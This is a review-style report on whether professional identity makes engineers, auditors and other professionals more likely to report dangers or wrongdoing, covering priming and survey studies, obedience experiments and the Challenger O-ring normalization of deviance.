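Interviews with working engineers give slightly more direct evidence because they describe real incidents, though only from the engineers' own point of view. *Early-Career Engineers' Views on the Ethical Climate of Professional Engineering Workplaces* (Alipio Corena and Claussen, 2026) analyzed interviews with 29 engineers. They learned what their workplace valued mainly from how managers and colleagues reacted when safety conflicted with cost or schedule. Formal training and value statements seemed to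 matter less. One engineer had read his company's code of conduct when he joined and had not looked at it since.

Santiago, a mechanical engineer in construction, was behind schedule on a light fixture that didn't meet safety standards. His supervisor told him to rig something up anyway. Santiago refused because the fixture could fail and injure someone, and the supervisor replied, "Aren't you guys engineers?" Both were appealing to the same profession, but to the supervisor a good engineer was someone who delivered the fixture.

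Some employers made it easier to raise concerns. Bart, a chemical engineer, found unusually high chlorine levels in a tanker, and he and a coworker asked the compliance team to check them against the permit, which gave him a written limit to point to. Sabrina, who worked on engines, had a harder case to make when her bosses and a senior engineer proposed reviewing fewer engines to save resources. Nothing had gone wrong yet, so she could only say that they might miss a fault that later made something blow up. She argued for keeping the full reviews and refused to put her name on a design without them.

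New engineers also learn when the rules are flexible. Shawn, who worked on a pharmaceutical product in very high demand, said managers sometimes found it hard to stop the line for safety when patients were waiting. The rules then got "bent", in his word, but not broken.

Chad, who worked for an aerospace company with military and commercial customers, compared its ethics to a black and white cookie. The white side was the quality of the work. The company always encouraged employees to report anything that might make a satellite fail, because a satellite gets only one launch. The black side was the products' purpose. Chad had moral objections to some of the weapons work, but employees were welcome to discuss it only if they agreed with the company's values. He could ask for a different assignment, but he thought that if this failed, an engineer who still objected would often have to quit.

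## What happens when people are reminded of their profession?

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of professional identity from the effects of traits that often accompany it. Engineers who care a lot about their profession may also be older, more senior or more conscientious than those who don't. An experiment avoids this problem by reminding randomly chosen participants of their profession and comparing them with the rest. The reminder, which psychologists call a prime, raises identity salience but leaves little time for identity strength to change.

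### The same people as engineers and as managers

*Different hats, different obligations* (Leavitt, Reynolds and colleagues, 2012) studied people who had two occupations at once. In one experiment, engineers who also worked as managers wrote about acting as an engineer, as a manager or as both. They then judged whether illegal gifts could be an acceptable way to win business. More than half of those who had written about being a manager thought the gifts might be acceptable, compared with 13% of those who had written about being an engineer. Every participant held both jobs, so the gap doesn't come from different kinds of people entering the two jobs.

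Leavitt and colleagues also studied army medics, who are both soldiers and medical workers. The medics were less willing to put a price on a human life when cued to think as medics than when cued to think as soldiers.

In their explanation, an occupational identity is a store of knowledge that a situation can bring to mind, including ideas about what one owes to whom. Some of these obligations are absolute, while others depend on a relationship. Someone thinking as an engineer might remember a rule against bribery that applies to everyone, and the same person thinking as a manager might remember the colleagues whose jobs depend on a contract. If this explanation is right, Robert Lund's boss may have changed which obligations came to Lund's mind by asking him to think like a manager before the Challenger launch.

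However, it is easy to apply a rule to bribery because the law already forbids it. When a danger is uncertain and nobody has broken a rule, thinking as an engineer could make someone think of the need for better data as readily as the duty to the public. The engineer-managers were also judging hypothetical gifts, so their answers could not lose them a customer.

### Auditors and the companies they check

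Auditors check companies' accounts for the benefit of investors and the public, but they work closely with those companies' staff. Accounting researchers have long worried that this closeness makes auditors lenient. In Bauer's *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments* (2015), auditors who identified more strongly with a client because they shared its values were more inclined to accept its preferred accounting treatment, even though they had no history with the client. Reminding them of their profession offset this effect and made them more skeptical.

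In a doctoral thesis that also reports two experiments, Bauer measured how strongly experienced auditors identified with their profession. Those who identified more strongly did not agree with the client any less, even after being reminded of their profession. Of the two factors, only the reminder made a difference, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that measure only the strength of professional identity.

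The accounting question in that experiment was ambiguous. When Bauer used a question with a clearer answer, he could not tell whether closeness to the client mattered. Closeness may matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is for an unprecedented danger.

A client can also remind auditors of their profession by accident. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes research in which auditors under explicit pressure from a client proposed smaller corrections than auditors under weaker, implicit pressure. But they pushed back when the pressure was intense enough to threaten their image of themselves as independent professionals. If engineers react similarly, a manager who pressures them gently may be more likely to get their signature than one who orders them to sign.

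Internal auditors are more like most engineers because they work for the organization they check. In *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments*, Burt and Libby (2021) found that reminding internal auditors of their profession led those who identified strongly with their organization to judge weaknesses in its controls (procedures for preventing errors and fraud) more severely.

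Burt's doctoral thesis, *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* (2014), gives detailed results from an experiment on the same question. Eighty-three internal auditors first read either their profession's code of ethics or an unrelated news article. They then rated four weaknesses from 1 to 7, imagining they had found them either in their own company or in one it had recently bought. The table shows how far each group's ratings were above or below the average.

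| What they read | Own company | Newly bought company |
|---|---|---|
| News article | −0.27 | +0.03 |
| Code of ethics | +0.33 | −0.08 |

Auditors who read the article were somewhat lenient toward their own company. Those who read the code rated the same weaknesses at their own company 0.6 points higher, while the code made little difference to ratings of the unfamiliar company. Burt had expected the code to make auditors judge both companies alike, but it made them stricter toward their own.

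This experiment is useful because it measures whether people judge a problem to be serious, which most studies of reporting skip. In the invented example at the start of this report, a stronger professional identity made engineers less likely to take a danger seriously. Here, reminding auditors of their profession had the opposite effect. But the auditors did not have to find the weaknesses themselves. The reminder also had them do more than think about their profession. They read the code, compared it with their own department's or profession's code, and confirmed that they followed it or a similar one. Someone who has just done that may rate a problem as severe to be consistent, or because they guess that the researcher wants them to.

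In another experiment in the thesis, 85 participants imagined that an auditor was interviewing them about weaknesses in their employer's controls. For severe weaknesses, they were about one point more willing, on a seven-point scale, to tell an internal auditor than an external one. For minor weaknesses, the type of auditor made almost no difference. Participants facing the external auditor gave more weight to possible repercussions and to avoiding harm to the organization. People may therefore report the most serious problems to a colleague, whose loyalty to the company could make those problems seem less serious.

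### When feeling professional becomes a license

In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on a proposal to restrict the consulting services that auditors could provide. Accounting firms objected, and their leaders cited their staff's professionalism. "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being," said a representative of the accountants' professional institute. Soon afterward Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and it emerged that its auditor had ignored the company's practices.

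*Professionalism and Moral Behavior*, a doctoral dissertation by Kouchaki Nejad Eramsadati (2012), begins with these hearings and argues that professionalism is part of the problem. The argument is based on moral licensing, the tendency of people who have reason to think of themselves as good to behave worse afterward. One explanation, moral credits, is that people know what they are about to do is wrong but feel they have earned it. The other, moral credentials, is that their good opinion of themselves changes how they see the act, so it doesn't look wrong.

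Either moral credits or moral credentials could keep an engineer quiet about a danger. An engineer with moral credits might think that after years of careful work she can let one doubtful test go. If she has moral credentials, she might think that her decision not to pursue the result must have been careful because she is a careful person. The second mistake would be harder to correct because she wouldn't notice that she had neglected anything.

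In Kouchaki Nejad Eramsadati's first study, 34 MBA students read a story about a new employee's first week at work and imagined being that person. In one version, the employee joined a firm to work as a professional. The other version did not mention professions. The students then advised a stranger who was guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. The students knew that the true number was between 2,000 and 2,200, and that they would win more tickets in a $100 lottery if the stranger guessed higher. Students who had imagined being a professional gave an average figure of 3,767, compared with 2,225 in the other group.

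That gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because answers in the professional group varied enormously. If the two groups were the same size, three or four students who answered 10,000, the highest number allowed, could account for almost all of the gap. The difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, which chance alone would cross about one time in twenty.

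The second study tested whether people had to see themselves as professionals or only had to have professionalism in mind. In it, 101 undergraduates read one of the two stories, either as if they were the employee or as outside observers. They then looked at 100 brief displays of dots and reported whether the left or right side had more. Each answer of "right" paid 5 cents and each answer of "left" paid half a cent, whether or not it was correct.

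Students who had imagined being the professional chose the right side 75 times on average, compared with 60 to 62 times in the other three groups. This fits the theory, since reading about a professional from the outside seemed to have no effect. But the test of whether perspective changed the story's effect fell just short of statistical significance, and the extra 15 choices were worth only about 70 cents.

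In the third study, 276 working adults rated how strongly they saw themselves as professionals and gave advice about jelly beans. Half did the rating first and half gave the advice first, but the order made no significant difference. Those with higher ratings gave more inflated advice, but the ratings explained only about 3% of the variation. People in professional and technical jobs, a category that included doctors, engineers and accountants, gave an average of 3,334, compared with 2,821 for everyone else. This study didn't assign anyone an identity, so some other difference between the groups could explain the results.

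Kouchaki Nejad Eramsadati acknowledges that she did not test whether licensing caused these results. A story about joining a prestigious firm may instead have made participants think about success and money. In the third study, her definition of a professional referred to relevant qualifications and "certain ways of conducting" oneself at work, but did not mention serving the public.

Bauer, Bucaro and Estep (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting*, tested licensing in a situation closer to flagging. In their experiment, auditors became more willing to accept a client's aggressive accounting after reporting a material weakness, which is a serious flaw in a company's controls over its financial reporting. An engineer who has raised one safety concern might likewise be more lenient about the next, perhaps because she feels she has shown her independence. If so,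 her first warning would be weak evidence that she will give another.

### When people doubt that they belong

Kouchaki Nejad Eramsadati expected moral lapses from people who feel securely professional. In *Incomplete professional identity goals override moral concerns*, Marquardt, Gantman and colleagues (2016) looked for them in people who had reason to doubt they would succeed in their profession. They drew on self-completion theory, which holds that people committed to an identity collect signs that they have it, such as degrees, achievements or the right clothes. If they fail to get one sign, they look for another. General reassurance, such as hearing that they are a good friend, doesn't help, because it isn't a sign of the identity they want.

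In the first study, business students at the University of Konstanz took a logic test that supposedly measured their potential in business. The final sample was 33 students who had said that failing to graduate in business would be bad for them. The researchers gave them false results, either good or bad, and then showed them how business experts had solved five problems. The students knew that the solutions, which included breaking an agreement to make up for lost profit, were immoral. Students with bad results endorsed the solutions more than students with good results did.

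In the second study, committed law students showed a similar pattern, this time by saying they had done immoral things themselves. In the third, high school seniors who wanted careers in science, technology, engineering or mathematics received false feedback on their abilities. Those who received negative feedback were more likely to claim personality traits associated with both success in the field and immoral behavior.

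The researchers measured only what participants endorsed or said about themselves, so a student who approved of breaking a contract might never break one. The theory still suggests how commitment to a profession could discourage flagging. A new engineer who has just had a design rejected may badly want to look like a real engineer. If her colleagues think real engineers stay calm and deliver on time, she may be especially reluctant to raise a doubt. But the same insecurity could make her look harder for faults if her colleagues admire people who find them.

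An earlier experiment that Marquardt and colleagues describe supports this second possibility. Participants who cared about being environmentally friendly shopped in a simulated grocery store, and some were then told that they had chosen fewer green products than an average student. Those participants later recycled more when they cleaned up after another task. Similar feedback made business students approve of broken contracts. Both results make sense if each group turned to whatever it saw as typical of the person it wanted to be.

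### The banker experiment

The best-known experiment on professional identity and dishonesty is by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), who studied 128 employees of a bank. Some answered questions about their jobs, and the others answered questions about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss could earn about $20, so a banker could make up to $200 by lying. The researchers couldn't tell which individuals had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half the time.

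Bankers who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, compared with 51.6% for those who had answered questions about leisure. If nobody reported a win as a loss, the work group misreported about 16% of its losing tosses and the leisure group about 3%. Employees in other industries did not become more dishonest after thinking about their work. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal concluded that the culture of banking undermined honesty, which is a claim about the content of a banker's identity.

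Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, accepted the figures but questioned this conclusion. They suggested that the bankers may have known the public considered them dishonest and behaved as people expected. Questions about banking may also have made them think about money, or about deserving a reward for a stressful job.

Vranka and Houdek also pointed out that questions about leisure are not neutral. In a related experiment, students who answered the leisure questions reported winning 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the bankers who had thought about work. Thinking about leisure may therefore have made the bankers more honest. Vranka and Houdek recommended using several comparison groups, because an effect that appears in comparison with only one group may come from that group.

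Five years later, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 1,282 people, including 768 bankers at one bank in the Asia Pacific region and one in the Middle East. They found no significant difference between bankers who had thought about work and those who had thought about leisure.

The Middle Eastern bank provides weaker evidence than the other bank. To check whether the reminder worked, the researchers had participants complete word fragments that could form banking terms. The reminder did not significantly increase the number of banking words there. Of the 71 bankers at that bank who had thought about work, 47 completed a fragment ending in "ock" as "clock" and two as "stock". The reminder may have failed, or the test may have suited investment bankers better than employees of a commercial bank.

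At the Asia Pacific bank, the reminder increased the number of banking words, and the sample of 620 was almost five times the size of the original study's. Bankers reported more wins than a fair coin would give with or without the reminder, which added only about a tenth of a winning toss. About 30% said they knew of similar research, but the reminder also made no significant difference among the rest. This is fairly strong evidence that thinking about work did not make these bankers more dishonest.

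The later study is weaker evidence about banks in general. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed to take part. After the publicity around the first study, only banks confident in their culture may have been willing to let researchers test it. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal focused their reply on this selective participation. The same problem would affect a study of safety reporting at engineering firms or AI companies, where the organizations with the most to hide would probably be the least likely to cooperate.

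Another difference is that the public expected bankers to be more dishonest than doctors in the original study but not in the new one. If the bankers in the original study were acting out a bad reputation, bankers without one might not show the effect.

### How much to trust a prime

The original banker result could be specific to one bank or due to chance, and a single experiment can't easily distinguish the two. Chance findings are common enough to take seriously. Replication Index, a site about the reliability of published research, cites work from 2026 in which only about half of originally statistically significant claims held up when researchers retested them.

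Small studies are especially likely to overestimate effects. With 34 students and such variable answers, a gap of about 1,500 jelly beans was barely enough for statistical significance. If being a professional really inflated advice by 300, a study of that size would usually miss the effect, and any significant result would be several times too large. Journals prefer positive results, so readers mostly see the exaggerated ones. Kouchaki Nejad Eramsadati's dissertation at least includes her weaker results.

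Writing about how to act as an engineer, or reading a code of ethics, gives people an obvious reason to judge differently. Answering a few questions about their job is a subtler reminder, and its effect on how they report a coin toss is harder to predict. But participants can more easily guess the study's purpose when the reminder is obvious. Both kinds of experiment usually measure what people do within minutes, while an engineer may have months to decide whether to pursue a concern.

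### What the reminder brings to mind

Leavitt and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of a result that depended on the content of an identity. The same kind of person judged the same gifts differently when reminded of being an engineer than when reminded of being a manager, so a reminder of work in general can't explain the gap. The auditor experiments also fit this pattern, because the profession expects auditors to be skeptical. In Marquardt and colleagues' results, the content was less flattering, since students endorsed whatever they thought successful people in the field did.

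Kouchaki Nejad Eramsadati reports that imagining themselves as professionals made people less honest, and argues that this happened because they associated professionalism with integrity. Her results are harder to reconcile with the idea that an identity with good content always leads to good conduct.

The results may differ because her story reminded people that they were professionals but not of any particular duty. No profession has a rule about jelly beans, whereas Burt's auditors had just read a code meant to keep them objective and then did a task that required objectivity. Reminding people of a specific duty may help them carry it out, while reminding engineers how trustworthy they are may only reassure them. If so, telling engineers before a safety review that they are highly qualified professionals could do harm, and reminding them that they must report a danger even if management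 disagrees could do good.

The content of a professional identity can be used to explain any result, because whatever a group of bankers does, a researcher can decide afterward that their identity must have included it. To test the idea, researchers have to find out first what people think a good member of the profession does, and then predict how a reminder will affect them. Rahwan and colleagues partly tried this by asking bankers how many wins they expected their colleagues to report. At the Middle Eastern bank, those who had thought about work expected slightly more wins, though the difference was not quite significant. At the larger bank, expectations did not change.

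None of these experiments measured whether anyone reported a catastrophic risk. The tasks involved gifts, accounts, coins and jelly beans, and in most of them the dishonest choice was easy to recognize. A more relevant experiment would give working engineers a long set of test results containing a possible hazard that is easy to miss. It would remind some of them that the public's safety comes first, remind others that engineers are skilled and respected, and give the rest neither reminder. The researchers would then count how many noticed the hazard, how many mentioned it without being asked, and how many raised it again after a supervisor ignored them.

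## Do people committed to their profession report more often?

Committed professionals tend to say they would report a problem at work more readily. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires that ask people how much their profession means to them and what they would do about a problem, because researchers can't randomly assign long-term commitment the way they can randomly assign reminders of someone's profession. It is much less certain that committed professionals actually report more, since people greatly overestimate their own willingness to speak up.

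### Auditors who catch a supervisor

*Whistleblowing in Audit Firms* (Taylor and Curtis, 2007) surveyed 120 audit seniors at an international accounting firm, with an average of about three years' experience. Each read three stories about a supervisor who broke the profession's rules. In one, the supervisor told an auditor to sign off on a procedure nobody had completed. In another, the supervisor had a job offer from the client. In the third, the supervisor was driving a car that belonged to the client, a car dealership.

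The auditors rated how likely they would be to report each supervisor, how far up the firm they would take the matter, and whether they would support a colleague who reported it. The questionnaire covered only reports inside the firm. Taylor and Curtis measured professional identity with statements about pride in being an auditor and about feeling responsible for upholding the profession's standards. The questionnaire that Hekman and colleagues gave to doctors had no similar statements about responsibility.

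The table shows how strongly three factors correlated with the auditors' answers. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

| Factor | Likelihood of reporting | Persistence | Support for a colleague who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger professional identity | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Putting the firm before colleagues | 0.26 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Seeing the violation as serious and one's own responsibility | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

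Professional identity accounted for about 14% of the variation in how likely auditors said they were to report (a correlation of 0.37). How they saw the violation mattered considerably more.

When Taylor and Curtis considered all three factors together, professional identity still predicted the likelihood of reporting but no longer predicted persistence. Commitment to the firm predicted only persistence. The published version, *An examination of the layers of workplace influences in ethical judgments* (2009), concludes that professional identity makes a first report more likely and that commitment to the organization increases persistence.

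That contrast is weaker than it sounds. Taken separately, professional identity and commitment to the firm had almost the same correlation with persistence. Auditors who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other, so in a sample of 120, a few people's answers could change how much of the association with persistence the analysis attributed to each. The analysis also held constant how responsible the auditors felt. If professional identity works partly by making people feel responsible, this adjustment hides some of its effect.

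"Commitment to the organization" also has a narrow meaning here. In all three statements that measured it, auditors ranked their firm against their coworkers. Those who put coworkers first were less inclined to persist, but only when they considered the violations serious. In these stories, reporting the supervisor would also have protected the firm, so the result doesn't show that loyal employees would keep objecting to a danger that the firm's leaders had decided to accept.

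The 2007 paper also leaves some doubt about the direction of the identity result. On its questionnaire, 1 meant strong agreement and 5 meant strong disagreement, and the average answer about professional identity works out to 2.3. If low scores meant a strong identity, the correlations don't support the paper's conclusion unless Taylor and Curtis reversed the scale before calculating them. They presumably did, since the published version reports the same finding.

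### Acting on a suspicion

In an experiment reported in *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action* (Ortegren, Downen and Kim, 2022), senior auditors judged how likely it was that a client's accounts were wrong and how far they trusted the client's explanations. They also said how likely they were to propose a correction, and how large it would be. Their intended actions were less skeptical than their judgments, but the two were more closely linked among auditors who were more committed to their profession.

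Committed engineers may be more likely to raise a hazard they judge serious, but also more likely to drop one they judge negligible. Their commitment therefore helps only if their judgment is right.

Hospital nurses can encounter problems that could kill someone. In a 2008 survey, Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Rangaraj Ramanujam found that nurses who were more committed to their profession were less likely to keep concerns about their work to themselves. The link was stronger in workgroups where nurses thought decisions were made fairly. A nurse who wants patients treated well has little reason to mention a problem if she thinks nobody will consider it fairly.

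### Engineers

There is very little survey evidence of this kind on engineers. *"Uninvolved" Professionals and Technical Disasters* (1987) reports a survey on whistleblowing in which 40% of working engineers would rather not get involved when they noticed questionable conduct that could endanger the public. This figure, one of the few about danger rather than fraud, shows that belonging to a profession with a paramount duty to protect the public doesn't guarantee that someone will act on it. It can't show whether the 40% were less committed to engineering than the rest. The article attributes some of this reluctance to engineers' fear that others will overrule their professional judgment. One of its proposed remedies is more professional esprit de corps, which assumes that a stronger professional identity would help.

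In *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Payne (2023) measured engineers' identity and their willingness to do wrong for their employer's benefit, for example by misrepresenting the truth to make the employer look good. He surveyed 281 professional engineers who belonged to the American Society of Civil Engineers or worked for a civil engineering firm based in Chicago. Such wrongdoing is different from failing to report a danger, but the two overlap because it can include withholding information from a customer.

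Earlier studies had linked this willingness to strong organizational identification. Payne found no such link among engineers. The correlation was −0.04 for identification with the employer and 0.002 for identification with the profession. With 281 people, a true correlation much larger than about 0.1 in either direction would be surprising.

But hardly anyone admitted to being willing. The average answer was 1.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, which left little room for any factor to make a difference. Payne also adapted the questionnaire that Hekman and colleagues used, which leaves out the profession's duties.

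Willingness to do wrong was much more closely related to how readily engineers excused unethical behavior, with a correlation of 0.59. Engineers who placed more importance on being caring, fair and generous were somewhat less prone to excusing it. Payne's results therefore suggest that engineers' personal values matter more than how strongly they identify with their profession or employer.

### Why loyal members sometimes dissent

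The psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model, from 2008, explains why the people most attached to a group are often willing to criticize it. Strongly attached members usually follow the group's norms, but they also care what happens to the group, so they have a reason to object if they come to believe that a norm is harming it. Members who care less may see the same harm and keep quiet or leave.

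The model predicts that an engineer loyal to her employer will object to a rushed launch if she thinks a failure would ruin the company. If she thinks the company will profit and only outsiders will suffer, her loyalty gives her no reason to object. The model also predicts that engineers committed to their profession will challenge their colleagues' habits, such as demanding proof of danger before delaying a project, once they believe those habits are damaging engineering. Until then, they will probably defend the habits.

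*The social psychology of whistleblowing* (Anvari, Wenzel and colleagues, 2019) examines the more drastic step of disclosing one's own group's wrongdoing to an outside agency. It explains such disclosures through people's social identities and the forms of power available to them. Most people belong to several groups, so an outsider to one group may be an insider to another. Applied to engineers, this suggests that an engineer who thinks of herself mainly as an employee will see a safety regulator as an outsider. If she thinks of herself mainly as an engineer, the regulator's engineers may seem like colleagues, and contacting them may feel less like a betrayal.

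In both models, a strong identity can lead to either silence or dissent. The outcome depends on what the person thinks is good for the group in Packer's model, and more on which group she has in mind in a social identity account. Taylor and Curtis's results fit Packer's model fairly well, since commitment to the firm was associated with persisting with reports inside it when the violations seemed serious. Their survey can't test the prediction about regulators because it didn't ask about outside reports.

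Both mechanisms might be weak in a new field. If most machine learning researchers regard a risky practice as normal, a researcher who identifies strongly with the field may see no conflict between its norms and its welfare. In that case, thinking of herself as a researcher also won't give her a different standard from her employer's.

### What people predict and what they do

Most of these studies relied on what people said they would do. This is normal in whistleblowing research, partly because real whistleblowers are hard to find and companies are reluctant to help. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the factors behind decisions to report. Only 30 (14%) covered past events. The rest used hypothetical cases or people's general views.

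Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, in *To defy or not to defy* (2012), showed how misleading such answers can be. An experimenter told 149 students that a sensory deprivation study was dangerous and asked them to help recruit other students by writing an enthusiastic message that concealed the risks. They could comply, refuse, or report him to a higher authority. The researchers asked a separate group of 138 people what they would do in that situation.

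Only 4% of the people who made predictions thought they would comply. In the experiment, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter.

Bocchiaro and colleagues found no significant personality differences between people who complied, refused or reported. This is weaker evidence against the importance of personal traits than it appears, because only about 13 of the 149 participants (9%) reported. Fischer et al. (2024) point out in *The role of personality in whistleblowing* that some of the correlations between personality and reporting were medium-sized, though none was statistically significant.

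*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017), a larger follow-up with 600 students in Italy, again found a wide gap between predicted and actual refusal. Among students who read a description of the situation, 86% said they would refuse, but only 21% of those who faced it did. When two people posing as participants objected first, 76% refused. Merely hearing that earlier students had refused made no significant difference.

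Students with less authoritarian attitudes were more likely to refuse, but a typical difference in authoritarianism changed the odds of refusal by about a third, while two dissenting companions multiplied them by about 12. If professional identity has an effect about as large as authoritarianism's, knowing engineers' attitudes would be less useful for predicting whether they report a danger than knowing whether the people around them also object.

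These students had a few minutes to decide and no profession to draw on. An engineer can think about a problem overnight and look up the code of ethics. She also has more to lose, since the students risked only an awkward conversation and a few euros.

### Do the same factors matter in real cases?

If committed professionals are more likely to report than others, a survey could detect the difference even if everyone overestimated their own willingness to report. The harder problem is that the factors that lead people to intend to report may differ from those that lead them to do it.

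*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intentions to report than to actual reporting. So the correlation of 0.37 between auditors' professional identity and their stated likelihood of reporting would probably be smaller for actual reports.

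Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, defends using people's stated intentions to study reporting. He surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud, at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the others whether they would report one. Fear of retaliation discouraged both actual and intended reporting, and company measures such as training and codes of conduct encouraged both. Oelrich concludes that asking about intentions shows which factors matter but not how much each one matters.

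In Oelrich's main analysis, fear of retaliation affected real decisions four times as strongly as hypothetical ones. The scoring may explain part of that gap. People describing a real case could answer only yes or no, which he scored as 5 or 1, while people considering a hypothetical case could choose anything from 1 to 5. When he compared the real cases with only the firmest hypothetical answers, fear had similar effects in both. He didn't measure professional identity, so his defense of intention surveys may not apply to it.

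A question about whether an auditor would report a violation is also partly a question about what kind of professional they are. An auditor with a strong professional identity has more reason to give the answer a good auditor would give, and may sincerely believe it. This would produce a correlation between identity and intended reporting even if identity had no effect on what auditors did.

### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

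*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees that covered real and hypothetical reporting. Of the 3,770 respondents who had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year, 1,764 had reported it to someone with authority, 1,312 had not reported it at all, and 601 had told only friends, family, coworkers or an unspecified person.

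Dungan and colleagues compared what predicted these people's past reports with what predicted their answers about future ones.

| Factor | Would report | Had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others and public service | More likely | More likely |
| Worry about harming coworkers or the agency, or seeming disloyal | Less likely | Less likely |
| Fear of reprisal | Less likely | No clear link |
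| Seeing the agency as fair | No clear link | More likely |
| Doubts about proof or seriousness | No clear link | Less likely |

Concern for others had the largest effect on actual reporting. Among those who had either reported to someone with authority or stayed silent, 57% had reported. A one-point increase on the five-point concern scale would raise that to about 64%, all else being equal. People who had spoken up may have described themselves as more public-spirited afterward, so some of this effect could be self-justification. In a second study, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing and found a similar pattern, but only for intentions.

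The result for loyalty seems to conflict with Taylor and Curtis's finding that people more committed to their firm were more persistent in reporting. But the federal survey measured loyalty by asking people how much they would be influenced by the harm a report might do to their group. A very loyal person could score low if she thought a report would protect the agency. Packer's model makes a similar distinction, in which a loyal member's behavior depends on what she thinks is good for the group.

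Dungan and colleagues left out the survey's questions about professional affiliation, so their analysis can't show whether committed professionals reported more. It does suggest which part of a professional identity to measure. Several of the statements about concern for others dealt with serving the public, which is a large part of what civil servants are supposed to value. The equivalent for engineers would be a belief in the paramount duty. Payne didn't ask engineers about any such duty, and found no link between their questionnaire answers and willingness to do wrong. Taylor and Curtis asked auditors about upholding standards, and found a moderate link with intended reporting. The two studies differed in many other ways, but their results are consistent with the idea that the content of an identity matters more than pride in it.

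Fear of reprisal is harder to interpret. Among the federal employees, it predicted whether people intended to report a problem but not whether they had reported one, while Oelrich found that it discouraged actual reports too. Oelrich asked people what they had feared in a particular case, whereas the federal employees said how much fear would affect them if they saw a problem tomorrow. Someone who reported a problem and then suffered for it might well be more afraid the next time.

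The most important result for catastrophic risks is that, in real cases, people who gave more weight to doubts about proof or seriousness were less likely to have reported. Such doubts made no clear difference when the survey asked employees whether they would report a wrongdoer, because employees answering that question already knew that someone had done wrong. Taylor and Curtis's study had the same limitation, because its auditors read stories about clear violations of their profession's code.

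Even the federal cases were mostly about waste. Only 4%, or about 150 cases, involved tolerating a danger to public health or safety. Those dangers were probably easier to recognize than an unprecedented risk from a new technology. An engineer who suspects that kind of risk will usually have more doubts than someone who sees an agency overpay a contractor.

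## How do competent engineers come to accept a danger?

A team can come to accept a danger without anyone being careless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) describes one way this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. She calls it the normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its own standard as acceptable. Writers have since applied the term well beyond spaceflight, including to AI companies.

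Vaughan developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that were meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

### How the standard moved

In Vaughan's account, the same cycle repeats many times. Engineers find something the design did not predict, identify a probable cause and estimate how bad it could get. They and their managers then judge the risk acceptable within that limit. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis. When the next anomaly appears, they compare it with what has already flown safely instead of with the original design.

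Each joint had a primary O-ring and a secondary O-ring as backup. The original design did not allow hot gas to touch either one. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident traces what happened to that standard at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters.

| When | What engineers found | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 test | The joint opened under pressure when it should have closed | Thiokol expected no significant problem, though some NASA engineers called the design unacceptable |
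| November 1981 flight | Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | Kept flying and left it out of the next top-level flight review |
| 1982 tests | The secondary O-ring might not work once the joint opened | Stopped classing the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 flight | Two more primary O-rings had eroded | Accepted some erosion, within a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
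| January 1985 flight | Gas had blown past primary O-rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 flight | A primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The limit in 1984 was the calculated maximum erosion. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure, which left a margin of about 5%. The damage in April 1985 was almost double the calculated maximum, but engineers explained that too. They thought the putty in the joint had hidden a faulty seal during a leak check, so they raised the pressure of the check. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the O-rings. In one type of joint, engineers had found damage only once in the first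 nine flights. After they raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, they found it on more than half of flights.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, agreed when a member of the Commission suggested that the criteria for flying had loosened as the damage got worse. NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which an O-ring failed in tests. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that engineers didn't understand the joint.

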